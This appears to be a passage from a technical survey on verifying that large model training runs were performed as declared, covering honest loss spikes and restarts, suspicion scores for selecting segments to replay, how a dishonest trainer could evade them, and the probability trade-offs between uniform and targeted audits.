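In *K2-Horizon*, the largest model trained in two phases. At the start of phase 2, the developers kept the weights but discarded the optimizer state, changed the data mixture and restarted the step counter. They then raised the learning rate from near zero to its peak over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of phase 1 and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of phase 2. A verifier with only the log could mistake this for two runs joined together. The trainer can prevent this by declaring the change in advance, which would also let the verifier confirm it by replaying that segment.

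Learning-rate schedules affect the signals more gradually. Weight changes are small during warm-up, while the learning rate is rising, and small again near the end if the schedule lowers it. *K2-V2* (2025), the same team's report on an earlier model, says the overall size of the weights stopped changing once the learning rate fell below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The team suspected that the updates had become too small to register at the numerical precision used. An honest run can therefore look almost like one in which the trainer did nothing.

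Some loss spikes come from unusual data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to sequences with very little variety, such as one token repeated across the model's entire context. Duplicate texts in the same data produced 16 regular dips in the loss in each phase. *BioMatrix* (2026), which covers models trained on text together with biological sequences and structures, says its spikes most likely came from occasional batches with high gradients. The loss recovered within a few steps, and checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike did about equally well on held-out data.

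The optimizer can also cause spikes by itself. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each update by a running estimate of recent gradient sizes. If gradients shrink for a while, the estimate shrinks too, and updates can become too large for training to remain stable. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) demonstrates this in a language model with 187 million parameters, which had fewer spikes when the estimate adapted faster.

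*K2-Horizon* gives unusually complete counts of honest spikes. Its score is much like Xia and colleagues', but it measures the level of the loss rather than its change, counts only upward deviations, and uses the median over the preceding 1 percent of the run instead of the whole run. A spike begins when the loss is more than five units above that median. The table covers the steps that led to each final model, and its segment counts are based on an assumed checkpoint every 250 steps.

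| Model | Segments | Spikes | Spikes per 100 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 billion parameters | 4,400 | 225 | 5.1 |
| 7 billion | 4,400 | 403 | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 4,400 | 100 | 2.3 |
| 36 billion | 4,400 | 30 | 0.7 |
| 375 billion | 1,800 | 154 | 8.6 |

If a verifier put 15 percent of the largest model's segments in a high-score group, the group would hold 270 segments. Segments with honest spikes could fill more than half of it, unless many spikes fell in the same segments. These segments would also rank near the top. In phase 1, the median spike peaked at about 17 units above normal and the largest at about 950.

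Spike counts are hard to predict from one model to another. The 3.7-billion and 36-billion models saw exactly the same batches in the same order, yet one had more than seven times as many spikes as the other, so bad batches alone cannot explain the difference. The timing of spikes also varies. In *K2-V2*, the vast majority came in the first 40 percent of training, but in the *K2-Horizon* runs that held the learning rate at its peak, only 43 to 67 percent came that early. A verifier relying on *K2-V2* might therefore expect too few false alarms later in training.

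Other runs have had no spikes. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports training a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without one, using an optimizer modified to prevent instability. A jump in loss would be much more informative in a run like that.

Gradient norms do little to separate honest spikes from fraud. In *K2-Horizon*'s largest model, an elevated norm predicted a spike only within the ten steps before it, and the team thinks the rise may be part of the spike itself. A score that adds gradient norms to loss jumps may therefore count the same honest event twice.

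### How often large runs restart

Restarts are even more common than spikes. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 graphics processors. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day if each server holds eight processors. Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions. The researchers estimate one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 processors.

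When a processor fails, they let its group drop out while the other groups continue, so the amount of data per step varies. This makes the log harder to judge, because a trainer who secretly drops part of each batch to save money would also process less data than declared.

Smaller clusters fail less often. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) reports a mean of four days between hardware failures and a longest uninterrupted session of 12 days. Not all restarts come from broken hardware. *MoFa* (2025) lists network faults, software errors and people stopping a run to adjust its settings among the ordinary causes.

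Older runs had similar trouble. In one extreme instance, dealing with failures took up 56 percent of the training time for Meta's OPT-175B, according to a survey cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026). For Llama 3, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 processors, or about one every three hours (also reported in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, 2026). If a verifier had cut that run into 1,000 segments, up to four in ten would have contained an interruption, which is too many for a restart to single out a suspicious segment.

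An honest training run can have a strange pattern of restarts. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss of *K2-Horizon*'s largest model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The software resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again in nearly the same place. This happened in five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538. Going back to step 196,000 stopped this spike, but more followed. Later, the software resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times before the developers went back to step 200,000.

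The developers discarded the failed attempts, along with many others. In phase 1, 69 percent of all spikes occurred on discarded branches. A log of only the steps leading to the final model would omit these spikes, so the verifier has to specify before training whether the trainer must also record discarded branches.

Silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error, is an honest fault that can raise the score and also make a segment fail its replay. If such an error gets into a checkpoint, the segment will fail on a healthy machine although nobody cheated. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 interruptions to numerical faults or silent corruption, and traced them to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights in a model with two trillion weights suddenly jumped by more than ten million. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions from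 silent corruption in the 54 days of Llama 3 training, and a Google estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini.

### What the score caught in test runs

Xia and colleagues measured how well their score finds fraud that nobody tries to hide. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and planted five violations in each run. The trainer quadrupled the learning rate at those steps in three runs and skipped the updates in three others. The high-score group contained 30 of the 200 steps.

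| Violation | In the high-score group, by run | Total | Chance of outranking an honest step, by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 | 3, 3 and 3 of 5 | 9 of 15 | 0.82, 0.77 and 0.73 |
| Skipped update | 0, 1 and 0 of 5 | 1 of 15 | 0.60, 0.67 and 0.42 |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen false step scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so a score with no predictive value would give 0.5. A high-score group chosen at random would contain about two of 15 violations. The actual high-score group contained four times as many learning-rate violations as expected by chance, but fewer skipped updates. Runs of 100 steps on a smaller model gave a similar result, with two of five and five of ten learning-rate violations in the high-score group, but none of five skipped updates.

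A score based on weight changes misses steps where the weights didn't move at all. When Xia and colleagues replayed the skipped update in their 100-step audit, they got a weight change of 0.062, while the log recorded zero. A search for zeros in the log would have found the skipped update.

The likely reason is that the score compares each step with the median of the whole run. A weight change cannot be negative, so a skipped update can fall below the median by at most the median's own value, while a quadrupled update can exceed it by several times that amount. The learning rate also fell along a cosine curve, which spread the honest weight changes over a wide range and made the unit b large. In the 100-step audit, an honest update moved the weights by 0.085 at step 35 but only by 0.062 at step 51.

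Suppose the weight change is roughly proportional to the learning rate, which falls along a cosine curve from 1 to 0. The median is then 0.5 and the unit b is about 0.52. The weight change of a skipped update therefore adds 0.5 / 0.52, or about 0.95, to its score. Honest steps at the start and end of the run get the same amount. Ordinary differences between batches can easily add as much through the loss change, while the skipped update barely affects the loss because it is one small step among 200.

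By the same calculation, a quadrupled update scores 6.7 at the start of the run and 2.9 at the halfway point. About 77 percent of the way through, the learning rate has fallen enough that a quadrupled update is exactly the median size and scores zero. This might explain why the group captured three of five in every run, since Xia and colleagues planted the violations at the same positions each time. Reusing the positions also means that the 15 violations of each type are five positions tested three times, which is weak evidence for a general capture rate.

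Comparing each step's weight change with those of nearby steps, as the *K2-Horizon* team does for the loss, should help catch skipped updates. If b is 5 percent of the median among nearby steps, a weight change of zero is 20b below that median. A separate test for a weight change of exactly zero would be simpler. Either test would help catch a careless trainer who logs the zero, without flagging the honest spikes that a comparison of loss levels flags.

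Xia and colleagues' runs were also short and had none of the hardware trouble of a large training run. In a long run, spikes and restarts that occur without any violation could take up places in the high-score group, so the capture rate for learning-rate violations could be lower than nine in 15.

### Sign flips and poisoned labels

Nguyen and colleagues tried a larger set of signals on their three small networks. For every batch, the trainer reports at least 14 statistics, including the loss change, the weight change and the gradient norm. The verifier trains its own reference model and compares the trainer's statistics with those from the reference run.

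The most useful statistic against sign flips was the effective signal, which measures how far the entries of the gradient agree in sign. If ḡ is the mean of the entries and q the mean of their squares, the effective signal is

η = ḡ² / q

Suppose the trainer flips the sign of each entry with probability s. The sizes stay the same, so q doesn't change. On average, a share 1 − s of the mean survives and a share s turns negative, which leaves (1 − 2s)ḡ. Squaring this gives

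η′ ≈ (1 − 2s)² η

Flipping 10 percent of the entries reduces the effective signal to 64 percent of its value when none are flipped. Flipping 30 percent reduces it to 16 percent, and flipping half removes it almost entirely.

Nguyen and colleagues rejected a run if its average effective signal was below 40 percent of the reference run's. If honest runs matched the reference exactly, this test would catch trainers who flip more than about 18 percent of the entries. Honest runs were actually slightly below the reference, which put the limit between 14 and 18 percent. Consistent with this, the test caught every run with 30 or 50 percent of the entries flipped. At 10 percent, it caught none of the perceptrons or autoencoders and 29 percent of the convolutional networks.

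The test averages over the whole run, so it can miss violations confined to a small part. If a trainer flips 30 percent of the entries in only a tenth of the run, and the effective signal is otherwise constant, the average falls to about 92 percent and the run passes. If the same statistic were computed separately for each segment, it would fall to 16 percent where the flipping took place. This could make it a good suspicion score, although Nguyen and colleagues did not test it that way.

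To detect poisoned data, they used an Anomaly Transformer, a neural network that learns what normal sequences of the statistics look like and flags steps that don't fit. The trainer had flipped some labels for the perceptron, or inverted the pixels of some images for the autoencoder. A randomly chosen poisoned run looked more anomalous than a randomly chosen honest one with probability 0.98 for the perceptron and 1.00 for the autoencoder. These rankings are much better than those from Xia and colleagues' score, but they compare whole runs rather than single steps.

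A score that ranks well can still lead to wrong verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues first rejected runs in which the detector flagged more than 30 percent of the steps, but almost no run reached that level. They then tuned the limits for the detector and the effective signal together, so that the tests would reject fewer than 5 percent of honest runs. With a new reference run, the tests rejected an average of 5.2 to 9.6 percent of honest runs, depending on the network. Most of the excess came from a few unusual reference runs.

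A verifier who only wants to know where to replay could use the ranking despite these limits, but it would have saved no replays in these experiments because every segment of the tampered runs would fail. Verification also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model once, and most of that went into the reference run. Replaying every segment of the submitted run would have taken less.

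## When the cheater knows the selection rule

The trainers in Xia and colleagues' tests did not try to hide their violations. A trainer who knows the scoring formula can hide them better, because the score contains no randomness. Before committing to the log, the trainer can compute the full ranking and every segment's chance of replay. The trainer still can't predict which segments the verifier will draw, because the draw uses fresh randomness, but can tell which ones are unlikely to be drawn.

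### How evasion changes the odds

If the verifier always replays the highest-scoring segments, every other segment has an inclusion probability of zero. In a run of 200 segments with ten replays, a trainer who keeps five fabricated segments out of the top ten has no chance of being caught. Ten uniform draws would catch the same fraud 22.8 percent of the time. Replaying the top 100 segments doesn't help if the five fabricated ones rank in the lower half. The detection probability is still zero, compared with 97 percent for 100 uniform draws.

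Softer weights give every segment some chance of replay, but the trainer can still put the fabricated segments where that chance is lowest. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and 50 expected replays, with each segment's inclusion probability proportional to its score. One segment in ten scores 17 because of an honest loss spike, and the rest score 2. A segment with a spike then has a 24 percent chance of replay, and an ordinary one has a 2.9 percent chance. If five fabricated segments also score 2, independent draws catch the trainer 13.5 percent of the time, compared with 22.6 percent for equal odds. The trainer benefits even when the fabricated segments have ordinary scores, because honest spikes use up nearly half the replays.

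Xia and colleagues calculated how much a cheater who knows their selection rule could weaken it. The rule makes eight of ten draws from the high-score group (30 of 200 steps) and two from all the steps not yet drawn. In the runs with a quadrupled learning rate, three of the five false steps were in the group, so the rule had a 64 percent chance of drawing at least one false step. They then replaced the logged figures for the false steps with smooth ones, which moved all five out of the group. Only the last two draws could then hit a false step, and the chance fell to 5.2 percent. For a 90 percent chance, the verifier would need 19 draws before the smoothing and 92 after it, compared with 74 uniform draws. Xia and colleagues used finished logs and did not test a trainer who adapts during training, but the odds would be the same for any trainer who kept all five false steps out of the group.

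No weighting can avoid such losses entirely, because no rule has a better worst case than uniform selection. A hybrid policy limits them by guaranteeing a uniform minimum probability of selection, but in this example that minimum is only about 1 percent per step.

### What a sound subset would need

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) defeated the largest-updates rule in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. Their team included all seven researchers who had proposed the rule. The team also asked what a verifier would need in order to be sure about the whole run after replaying only some updates.

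Fang and colleagues propose replaying a representative subset of the run's updates. An update is invalid if its replay differs from the record by more than the tolerance, and a subset is representative if it contains at least one invalid update whenever the run does. A verifier who replays such a subset and finds no invalid update therefore knows that the rest of the run is valid. The full set of updates is always representative, but replaying it saves no work. Fang and colleagues assume that a smaller representative subset exists, and describe the problem of selecting one as open.

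A subset of updates is representative only if a fault outside it would cause a fault inside it. A score computed from each update alone cannot ensure this. Under the largest-updates rule, for example, the verifier replays only the largest updates, which can all be valid while a smaller one is not. Fang and colleagues conclude that the selection measure must depend on several updates and on the relations between them. Xia and colleagues compare each step with the run's median, which hardly meets this condition because a few false steps barely move the median.

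Always selecting a representative subset is especially hard when a run contains one fabricated segment and every later segment correctly continues from the one before it. Only the fabricated segment will fail its replay, so the rule would have to include that segment every time. Uniform selection doesn't guarantee this, but its chance of including the segment is known in advance and doesn't depend on what the trainer wrote in the log.

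### Fabricated logs that look honest

Tests by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a log can look genuine even when much of the run never took place. They fabricated runs by replacing the skipped steps with noisy copies of genuine statistics, then applied three detectors. These were the Anomaly Transformer that had worked well on poisoned data; an isolation forest, which flags records that are easy to separate from the rest; and a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data.

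Given one randomly chosen fabricated run and one randomly chosen honest run, each detector ranked the fabricated one as more anomalous with a probability of at most 0.56, where chance would give 0.5. No threshold can separate the two groups with scores this similar. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5 percent of honest runs would flag only about 8 percent of fabricated ones.

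The evidence is narrow, because the study tried one kind of fabrication on models with at most about 500,000 parameters. The forger also did not adapt to the detectors, which makes the result more worrying, because the copies got past three different detectors without any tuning.

The submitted statistics showed weights that kept changing, while the committed checkpoints stayed the same. The detectors used only the statistics, so they could not find this contradiction. A verifier who compared two neighbouring checkpoints from that part of the run would have found it without replaying any steps. This comparison would catch a forger who reuses checkpoints, but not one whose checkpoints differ.

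### Keeping the score secret

The verifier could hide the scoring formula. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models the gaming of a known scoring rule as a two-player game. It notes that people often cite gaming as a reason to keep such rules secret, for example in credit scoring, and acknowledges that good performance may sometimes require secrecy.

But keeping a rule secret can also make its predictions worse. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied people who try to learn a hidden rule so that they can game it. They compared hidden and published rules that were both designed to withstand gaming, and defined the "price of opacity" as the prediction error of the hidden rule minus that of the published one. They also gave a condition under which this difference is positive, which makes publishing the rule the better policy.

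According to Jin and colleagues, the client must above all keep its future choice of blocks secret, and that choice is safe if the client waits for the last commitment. If the client audits during training, the activity of the trusted execution environment can reveal how often the client checks and which parts of the run it prefers to check. The provider could then cheat more in the parts that the client rarely checks. Jin and colleagues recommend auditing after training where possible. Otherwise, the client can change its strategy often or sample uniformly, which leaves no preference for the provider to discover.

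Even an audit after training reveals the verifier's choices, because the trainer has to open every selected segment. In the earlier example of 1,000 segments, each of the 100 highest-scoring segments had a 32 percent chance of replay, so about 32 of the 50 replays fall in that group, compared with five under uniform selection. A trainer who has guessed the score can therefore confirm the guess from a single audit. The score may stay secret for only one run unless the verifier keeps changing it.

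Keeping the formula secret also gives little protection against a trainer who imitates an honest log. Nguyen and colleagues' forger did not need to know about the detectors, because copies of genuine statistics look ordinary under many formulas. Secrecy mainly protects against trainers who would otherwise tune their log to the formula.

### Checking the reported figures

Xia and colleagues' verifier recomputes the reported figures during replay, so it detects a false figure when it selects the segment that figure describes, even if the recorded weights are correct. Nguyen and colleagues propose recomputing their statistics in the same way but have not yet implemented this.

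Recomputing the figures makes false reports risky, but it doesn't make the verifier more likely to select the segments that contain them. If a trainer understates the weight change in a fabricated segment, the segment's score and its chance of replay both fall. The segment would have failed replay anyway, so the false figure only gives the verifier a second reason to reject it. Recomputation helps more when the tolerance is loose enough for a partly fabricated segment to pass. It also helps if the trainer falsifies figures in honest segments to change the ranking, because each of those segments will then fail if replayed.

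Another option is to score the relations between segments, as Fang and colleagues' requirement suggests. Nguyen and colleagues partly did this by applying the Anomaly Transformer to the statistics in windows of 30 steps. A separate test looked for copied stretches by comparing each step with the one exactly an epoch earlier. It would have rejected any run in which more than 5 percent of the steps were near-repeats, but it never rejected one because the forger's added noise made the copies differ enough.

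A trainer can easily preserve the relations between reported figures by copying a stretch of honest statistics. Relations between the figures and the checkpoints are harder to fake, but false figures can still agree with false checkpoints. Replaying the segment is the way to test the most important relation, which is whether one checkpoint follows from the previous one under the declared training procedure.

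### Making hidden changes spread

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, take a different approach. They choose which updates to replay at random, and try to make undeclared changes to the weights either visible or widespread. After every update, a recording program multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed matrix Q, which has far fewer columns than θ:

r = θQ

The result r is a projection, a compressed description of the weights. The program stores a hash of all the projections in a signed log. The columns of Q are generated from random numbers, then adjusted to have length one and be perpendicular to each other.

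The effect is easiest to see for a single row of weights and a Q with one column. The projection of that row is one number, a weighted sum of its entries. Changing one weight changes the sum. To keep the sum the same, the trainer would have to change at least two weights by amounts that cancel out. If Q has l columns, there are l different sums to preserve, and a change that preserves all of them must affect at least l + 1 weights in the row. In symbols, if δ is the change to the row, then

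δQ = 0 with δ ≠ 0 requires at least l + 1 non-zero entries in δ

This holds for almost every random Q, so any undeclared change either alters the projection or spreads over many weights in each row it affects.

The random replays are there to catch the widespread changes. The program decides whether to replay an update only after it has recorded the result, and in the tests it replayed 1 percent of updates. Each replay checks the projections, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. Suppose a change preserves the projections and the optimizer state but affects R rows of a model with M weights. If the program replays an update with probability p, its chance of catching the change is at least

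pR(l + 1) / M

apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography.

This guarantee can be very weak. If each row has 1,000 weights and Q has ten columns, a hidden change needs to affect only 11 weights per row. Even if the change affects every row, a 1 percent replay rate guarantees only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of catching it at that update. If it affects only a few rows, the guaranteed chance is much smaller.

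Undeclared training data is easier to catch because training on it normally changes the optimizer state as well, which makes any replay of that update fail. With a 1 percent replay rate, the program catches undeclared data used in 300 updates about 95 percent of the time, but catches data used in ten updates only 9.6 percent of the time, so a trainer who needs just a few updates will probably avoid detection.

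Liu and Sharma also tested an adversary who knew the projection. The adversary started from a model with 100 million parameters and tried to change the model's behaviour on chosen texts without changing its behaviour on training texts or its projection. The projection exposed every altered model they reported. Keeping the projection error small also reduced how much the adversary could change the model on the chosen texts without damaging it on the training texts. The adversary had restricted its changes to directions that the projection should miss, so the remaining differences in the projection presumably came from rounding, which the proofs do not cover because they assume exact arithmetic.

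The method also assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter the recording program. This is a demanding assumption against a well-funded developer, because the program runs on the trainer's own machine and is protected mainly by obfuscation. The random challenges must be fresh and independent, and each registered run must get only one attempt, with an aborted run counting as a failure. Otherwise the trainer could repeat the run until no replay happened to check a false update. For a model with two billion parameters, the system added at most 19 percent to training time and 11 percent to memory use.

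### When looking ordinary costs too much

A suspicion score can be useful even if no fabricated segment ever scores high. It helps when looking ordinary forces the cheater to commit a larger fraud or gain less from it.

Suppose a trainer could carry out a violation in five conspicuous segments. With equal odds of 5 percent per segment, the verifier would catch it 22.6 percent of the time. A weighted rule might give ordinary-looking segments only a 2 percent chance. If the trainer has to spread the violation over 13 segments to make them all look ordinary, the detection probability rises to 23.1 percent, slightly above the figure for equal odds. The break-even point is where the number of segments grows by a factor of

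ln(1 − 0.05) / ln(1 − 0.02) ≈ 2.5

With ten draws, Xia and colleagues' rule would not do as well as uniform selection until the trainer spread five false steps over 24.

Looking ordinary may also require extra computation from the trainer or make the violation less effective. Suppose a violation in one segment is worth 1 to the trainer and the penalty is 20 if the verifier catches it. At a 5 percent chance of replay, the expected gain is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so the trainer expects to lose by cheating. At 2 percent, the expected gain is 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58. The weighted rule then deters the trainer only if looking ordinary reduces the expected gain by at least 0.58, more than half of what the violation is worth.

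If the suspicion score uses figures that the trainer reports, a cheating trainer can make its segments look ordinary with almost no effort. Xia and colleagues' smoothing changed the logged numbers without changing the violations, and Nguyen and colleagues' forger only had to copy statistics it already had. A recording program like Liu and Sharma's could in principle sign the true loss and weight change for every update, so that the trainer could not invent them. Nobody has tested a suspicion score that uses signed values.

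If the figures were trustworthy, how much a cheater would have to give up to avoid suspicion would depend on the violation. Quadrupling the learning rate makes the weights move further, and reducing that movement to an ordinary size would undo much of the violation. A trainer who substitutes different data may not have to give up anything, because the weights can move by an ordinary amount in the wrong direction.

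Su and colleagues provide the best evidence that avoiding detection can deprive a provider of the whole benefit of cheating. Their verifier compares the provider's gradients with replayed ones and accepts only differences within the range seen in honest replays on different hardware. They tested a provider who knew this range and kept every change inside it while trying to alter selected outputs of the model. The attack never succeeded on the language, vision or image-generation models they tried.

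That result concerns the tolerance during replay, not the choice of segments. Hardware noise is small, so the provider had very little room to cheat. A suspicion score has to allow for much larger differences, because learning-rate schedules, unusual batches and restarts also change the figures in honest runs. A trainer can therefore deviate much further while still looking ordinary.

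## Mixing uniform and targeted draws

A verifier usually doesn't know whether it faces a crude cheater or an adaptive one. Moving replays from the uniform draws to the high-score group makes it more likely to catch a trainer whose fabricated segments score high, but less likely to catch one whose fabricated segments don't.

### The two-stage rule

Xia and colleagues' verifier makes two draws. The high-score group is the top fraction q of the ranking, so it has h = qN members, rounded up. A second number, α, sets the share of the budget meant for uniform draws. The verifier first draws

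s_H = (1 − α)s, rounded up

segments at random from the group, or the whole group if it is smaller than that. It then draws the remaining s_R = s − s_H segments uniformly from everything it has not yet drawn, including the group members left over from the first draw. Setting α to 1 gives uniform selection, and setting it to 0 spends everything on the group. Xia and colleagues used q = 15 percent and α = 0.2. They draw single steps rather than segments, but the probabilities work the same way.

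Suppose the trainer fabricated k segments and k_H of them are in the group. The verifier misses them all only if both draws miss. The first draw can be any of C(h, s_H) sets, and C(h − k_H, s_H) of those contain no fabricated segment. If it misses, s_H honest segments have left the pool. The pool then has N − s_H segments, including all k fabricated ones, so the second draw misses with probability C(N − s_H − k, s_R) / C(N − s_H, s_R). The chance of drawing at least one fabricated segment is therefore

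P = 1 − [C(h − k_H, s_H) / C(h, s_H)] × [C(N − s_H − k, s_R) / C(N − s_H, s_R)]

If the first draw is larger than the number of honest segments in the group, it must include a fabricated one, so P is 1.

### One example at several splits

For example, a run might have 200 segments, five of them fabricated, and a high-score group of 20. If the verifier can replay ten segments and splits them evenly, it draws five from the high-score group and then five from the 195 segments not yet drawn.

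If all five fabricated segments are in the group, the first draw misses all five with probability C(15, 5) / C(20, 5), or 19.4 percent. The second draw misses all five with probability C(190, 5) / C(195, 5), or 87.7 percent. Both draws miss 17.0 percent of the time, so the verifier catches the fraud 83.0 percent of the time. If only one fabricated segment is in the group, the first draw misses it with probability 15/20, and the overall detection probability is 34.2 percent. If none are in the group, only the second draw can catch the fraud, and the detection probability is 12.3 percent.

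The table gives the same calculation for other splits. Its last column assumes that the group holds either all five fabricated segments or none, and shows how likely it must be to hold all five for the split to match uniform selection.

| Draws from the group | Uniform draws | All 5 in the group | 1 in the group | None in the group | Chance of full capture needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 22.8% | 22.8% | 22.8% | – |
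| 2 | 8 | 55.1% | 26.9% | 18.8% | 11% |
| 5 | 5 | 83.0% | 34.2% | 12.3% | 15% |
| 8 | 2 | 95.2% | 43.1% | 5.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 0 | 98.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 23% |

The first draws from the group are the most useful. Moving two replays there raises the detection probability under full capture by 32 percentage points and lowers the worst-case probability by four. Moving the last two adds only three points under full capture and eliminates the remaining 5% chance of detecting a trainer who stays out of the group.

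If the score were worthless and the five fabricated segments were spread over the ranking at random, all the splits would average 22.8 percent, the same as uniform selection. A hybrid policy does worse than uniform selection only when fabricated segments land in the targeted group less often than chance would predict. This can happen by accident, as it did with most of Xia and colleagues' skipped updates, or because the trainer arranged it.

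### The break-even chance depends on the policy

For the even split, the break-even point comes from a short calculation. If c is the chance that the group holds all five fabricated segments and 1 − c the chance that it holds none, the even split beats uniform selection when

0.830c + 0.123(1 − c) > 0.228

which means c must exceed about 15 percent. With a single draw from the group the threshold is 10 percent, the group's share of the run.

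Estimating c from past cases can make these thresholds look easier to pass than they are. Suppose a verifier has audited uniformly for some years, and the group would have held all the fabricated segments in 60 percent of the frauds it found. It switches to the even split and expects to catch 54.7 percent of such frauds. But the earlier trainers had no reason to keep their fabricated segments out of the group, because scores didn't affect selection. Once scores do, some trainers will. If this lowers c to 20 percent, the even split catches 26.4 percent of frauds, barely more than uniform selection. If c falls to 10 percent, it catches 19.4 percent, which is less than uniform selection.

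So c has to be the chance of full capture after trainers have learned the rule. It depends on how many trainers are careless, how many lack the skill to adjust their logs, and how much less useful a violation becomes when they make it look ordinary. Tests with planted violations don't measure any of this unless the people planting them try to evade the suspicion score.

If the verifier knew what share of cheaters will never adapt, it could choose the split to match. Suppose those cheaters always land in the group and all others always avoid it. If 15 percent never adapt, the best of the five splits in the table takes two of the ten draws from the group and averages 24.3 percent. At 30 percent the even split is best, averaging 33.5 percent, and at 50 percent the best split takes eight draws from the group. A verifier who is unsure of the share should therefore start with only a few draws from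 the group.

An average over trainers can also hide a failure of deterrence. Xia and colleagues calculate that, to deter cheating, the penalty for getting caught must be more than (1 − P) / P times the gain from cheating undetected, where P is the probability of detection. That multiple is 3.4 for five fabricated segments under ten uniform draws. The even split has a 12.3 percent chance of catching an adaptive trainer, which raises the multiple to 7.1. If the verifier uses every draw on the group, no penalty deters that trainer. The policy could catch more frauds in total while giving the most capable trainers a reason to cheat.

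### Choosing the split from a floor

The verifier can avoid estimating c by first deciding what it needs against an adaptive trainer. A segment outside the group has an inclusion probability of s_R / (N − s_H), and this is the uniform floor. To guarantee a floor f with a total budget of s, the number of uniform draws must be at least

s_R = f(N − s) / (1 − f)

rounded up. In the example, a floor of 2.5 percent requires 4.9 uniform draws, so the verifier makes five and has five left for the group. A floor of 4 percent requires eight and leaves two. A floor of 5 percent requires all ten, since that is what uniform selection already gives every segment.

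The verifier can set the floor based on what a trainer stands to gain and lose, as it did the odds for segments of unequal value. If a single violation is worth 1 to the trainer and the penalty is 39, an inclusion probability of 1/40, or 2.5 percent, is just enough to remove the expected gain. The verifier can then use its remaining replays on suspicious segments, without predicting how trainers will react.

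If the verifier doesn't want to give up any protection, it has to replay more segments. To match the worst case of s₀ uniform draws, it needs

s_R ≥ s₀(1 − s_H / N)

uniform draws in addition to the s_H from the group. For five draws from the group, this comes to 9.75, so the verifier needs ten uniform draws and 15 replays in all. The detection probability is then 23.4 percent if the group holds none of the fabricated segments and 85.2 percent if it holds all five. If the verifier insists on splitting the budget evenly, it needs 20 replays. Targeting is therefore an extra expense on top of a full uniform audit. A verifier who can afford 15 replays could also make all of them uniform, which would catch the fraud 32.6 percent of the time wherever the trainer put it.

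Rounding can unintentionally remove the floor. Xia and colleagues' rule rounds the group's share up, so the uniform share rounds down. With α = 0.2, the verifier makes two uniform draws out of ten, one out of nine and none out of four. With no uniform draws, a trainer who stays out of the group is safe from replay, even though the published policy assigns a fifth of the budget to uniform draws. Xia and colleagues warn that this can happen at small budgets. The simplest remedy is to round the uniform share up. The verifier could also treat the fraction as a probability. With four replays and α = 0.2, it would then make one uniform draw 80 percent of the time, which keeps a floor of about 0.4 percent.

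Rounding can also change the size of the group. When Xia and colleagues' program computed 7 percent of 200 steps, floating-point error pushed the result slightly above 14, and the program rounded it up to 15. One extra member hardly changes the odds, but a trainer and a verifier whose programs round differently would disagree about which segments the verifier should draw. Specifying the group size in the protocol as a number instead of a percentage prevents this.

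Each draw from a smaller group is more likely to hit a fabricated segment, provided the fabricated segments are still in the group. In the example, an even split with a group of ten catches the fraud 99.7 percent of the time under full capture, compared with 83.0 percent for a group of 20 and 56.7 percent for a group of 40. With no capture, the rate is 12.3 percent for all three sizes. Xia and colleagues simulated 200-step runs in which nearly every fabricated step scored high. The verifier needed 74 uniform draws to have a 90 percent chance of drawing one of five fabricated steps, compared with 13 draws from a group containing 15 percent of the run and three from a group containing 5 percent. But a trainer can more easily keep fabricated segments out of a smaller group, and a violation is more likely to be left out because it happens to score just below the cutoff.

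When the simulated violations left no trace in the log, the two-stage rule always needed more draws than uniform selection. For 20 fabricated steps, it needed 48 draws, compared with 21 for uniform selection, because most of its draws went to a group that contained none of those steps in the worst simulated cases.

### Audit times in ReplayAudit

Xia and colleagues also tested whether fewer draws save time in a working system. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for 100 steps in one honest run and three tampered ones, saving a checkpoint every five steps. The trainer quadrupled the learning rate at five steps in one tampered run and at ten steps in another, and skipped five updates in the third. The high-score group contained 15 steps.

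They used the rankings of the tampered runs to work out the smallest number of draws that gave each policy at least a 90 percent chance of drawing a false step. They then ran audits of those sizes on the honest run. An audit of an honest run goes through every draw, while an audit of a tampered run stops at the first failure, so its length depends on how soon the verifier happens to reach a false step.

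| Planted violations | In the group | Uniform draws | Two-stage draws | Median time, uniform | Median time, two-stage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4, five steps | 2 | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate × 4, ten steps | 5 | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s | −67% |
| Five skipped updates | 0 | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s | +38% |
| Ten steps, hypothetical | 0 | 20 | 32 | 189 s | 291 s | +54% |

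Targeting cut the time for the learning-rate violations by at least half, even though the group contained at most half of them. For the skipped updates, targeting was slower than uniform selection because the verifier needed nine more draws to make up for those it used on the group.

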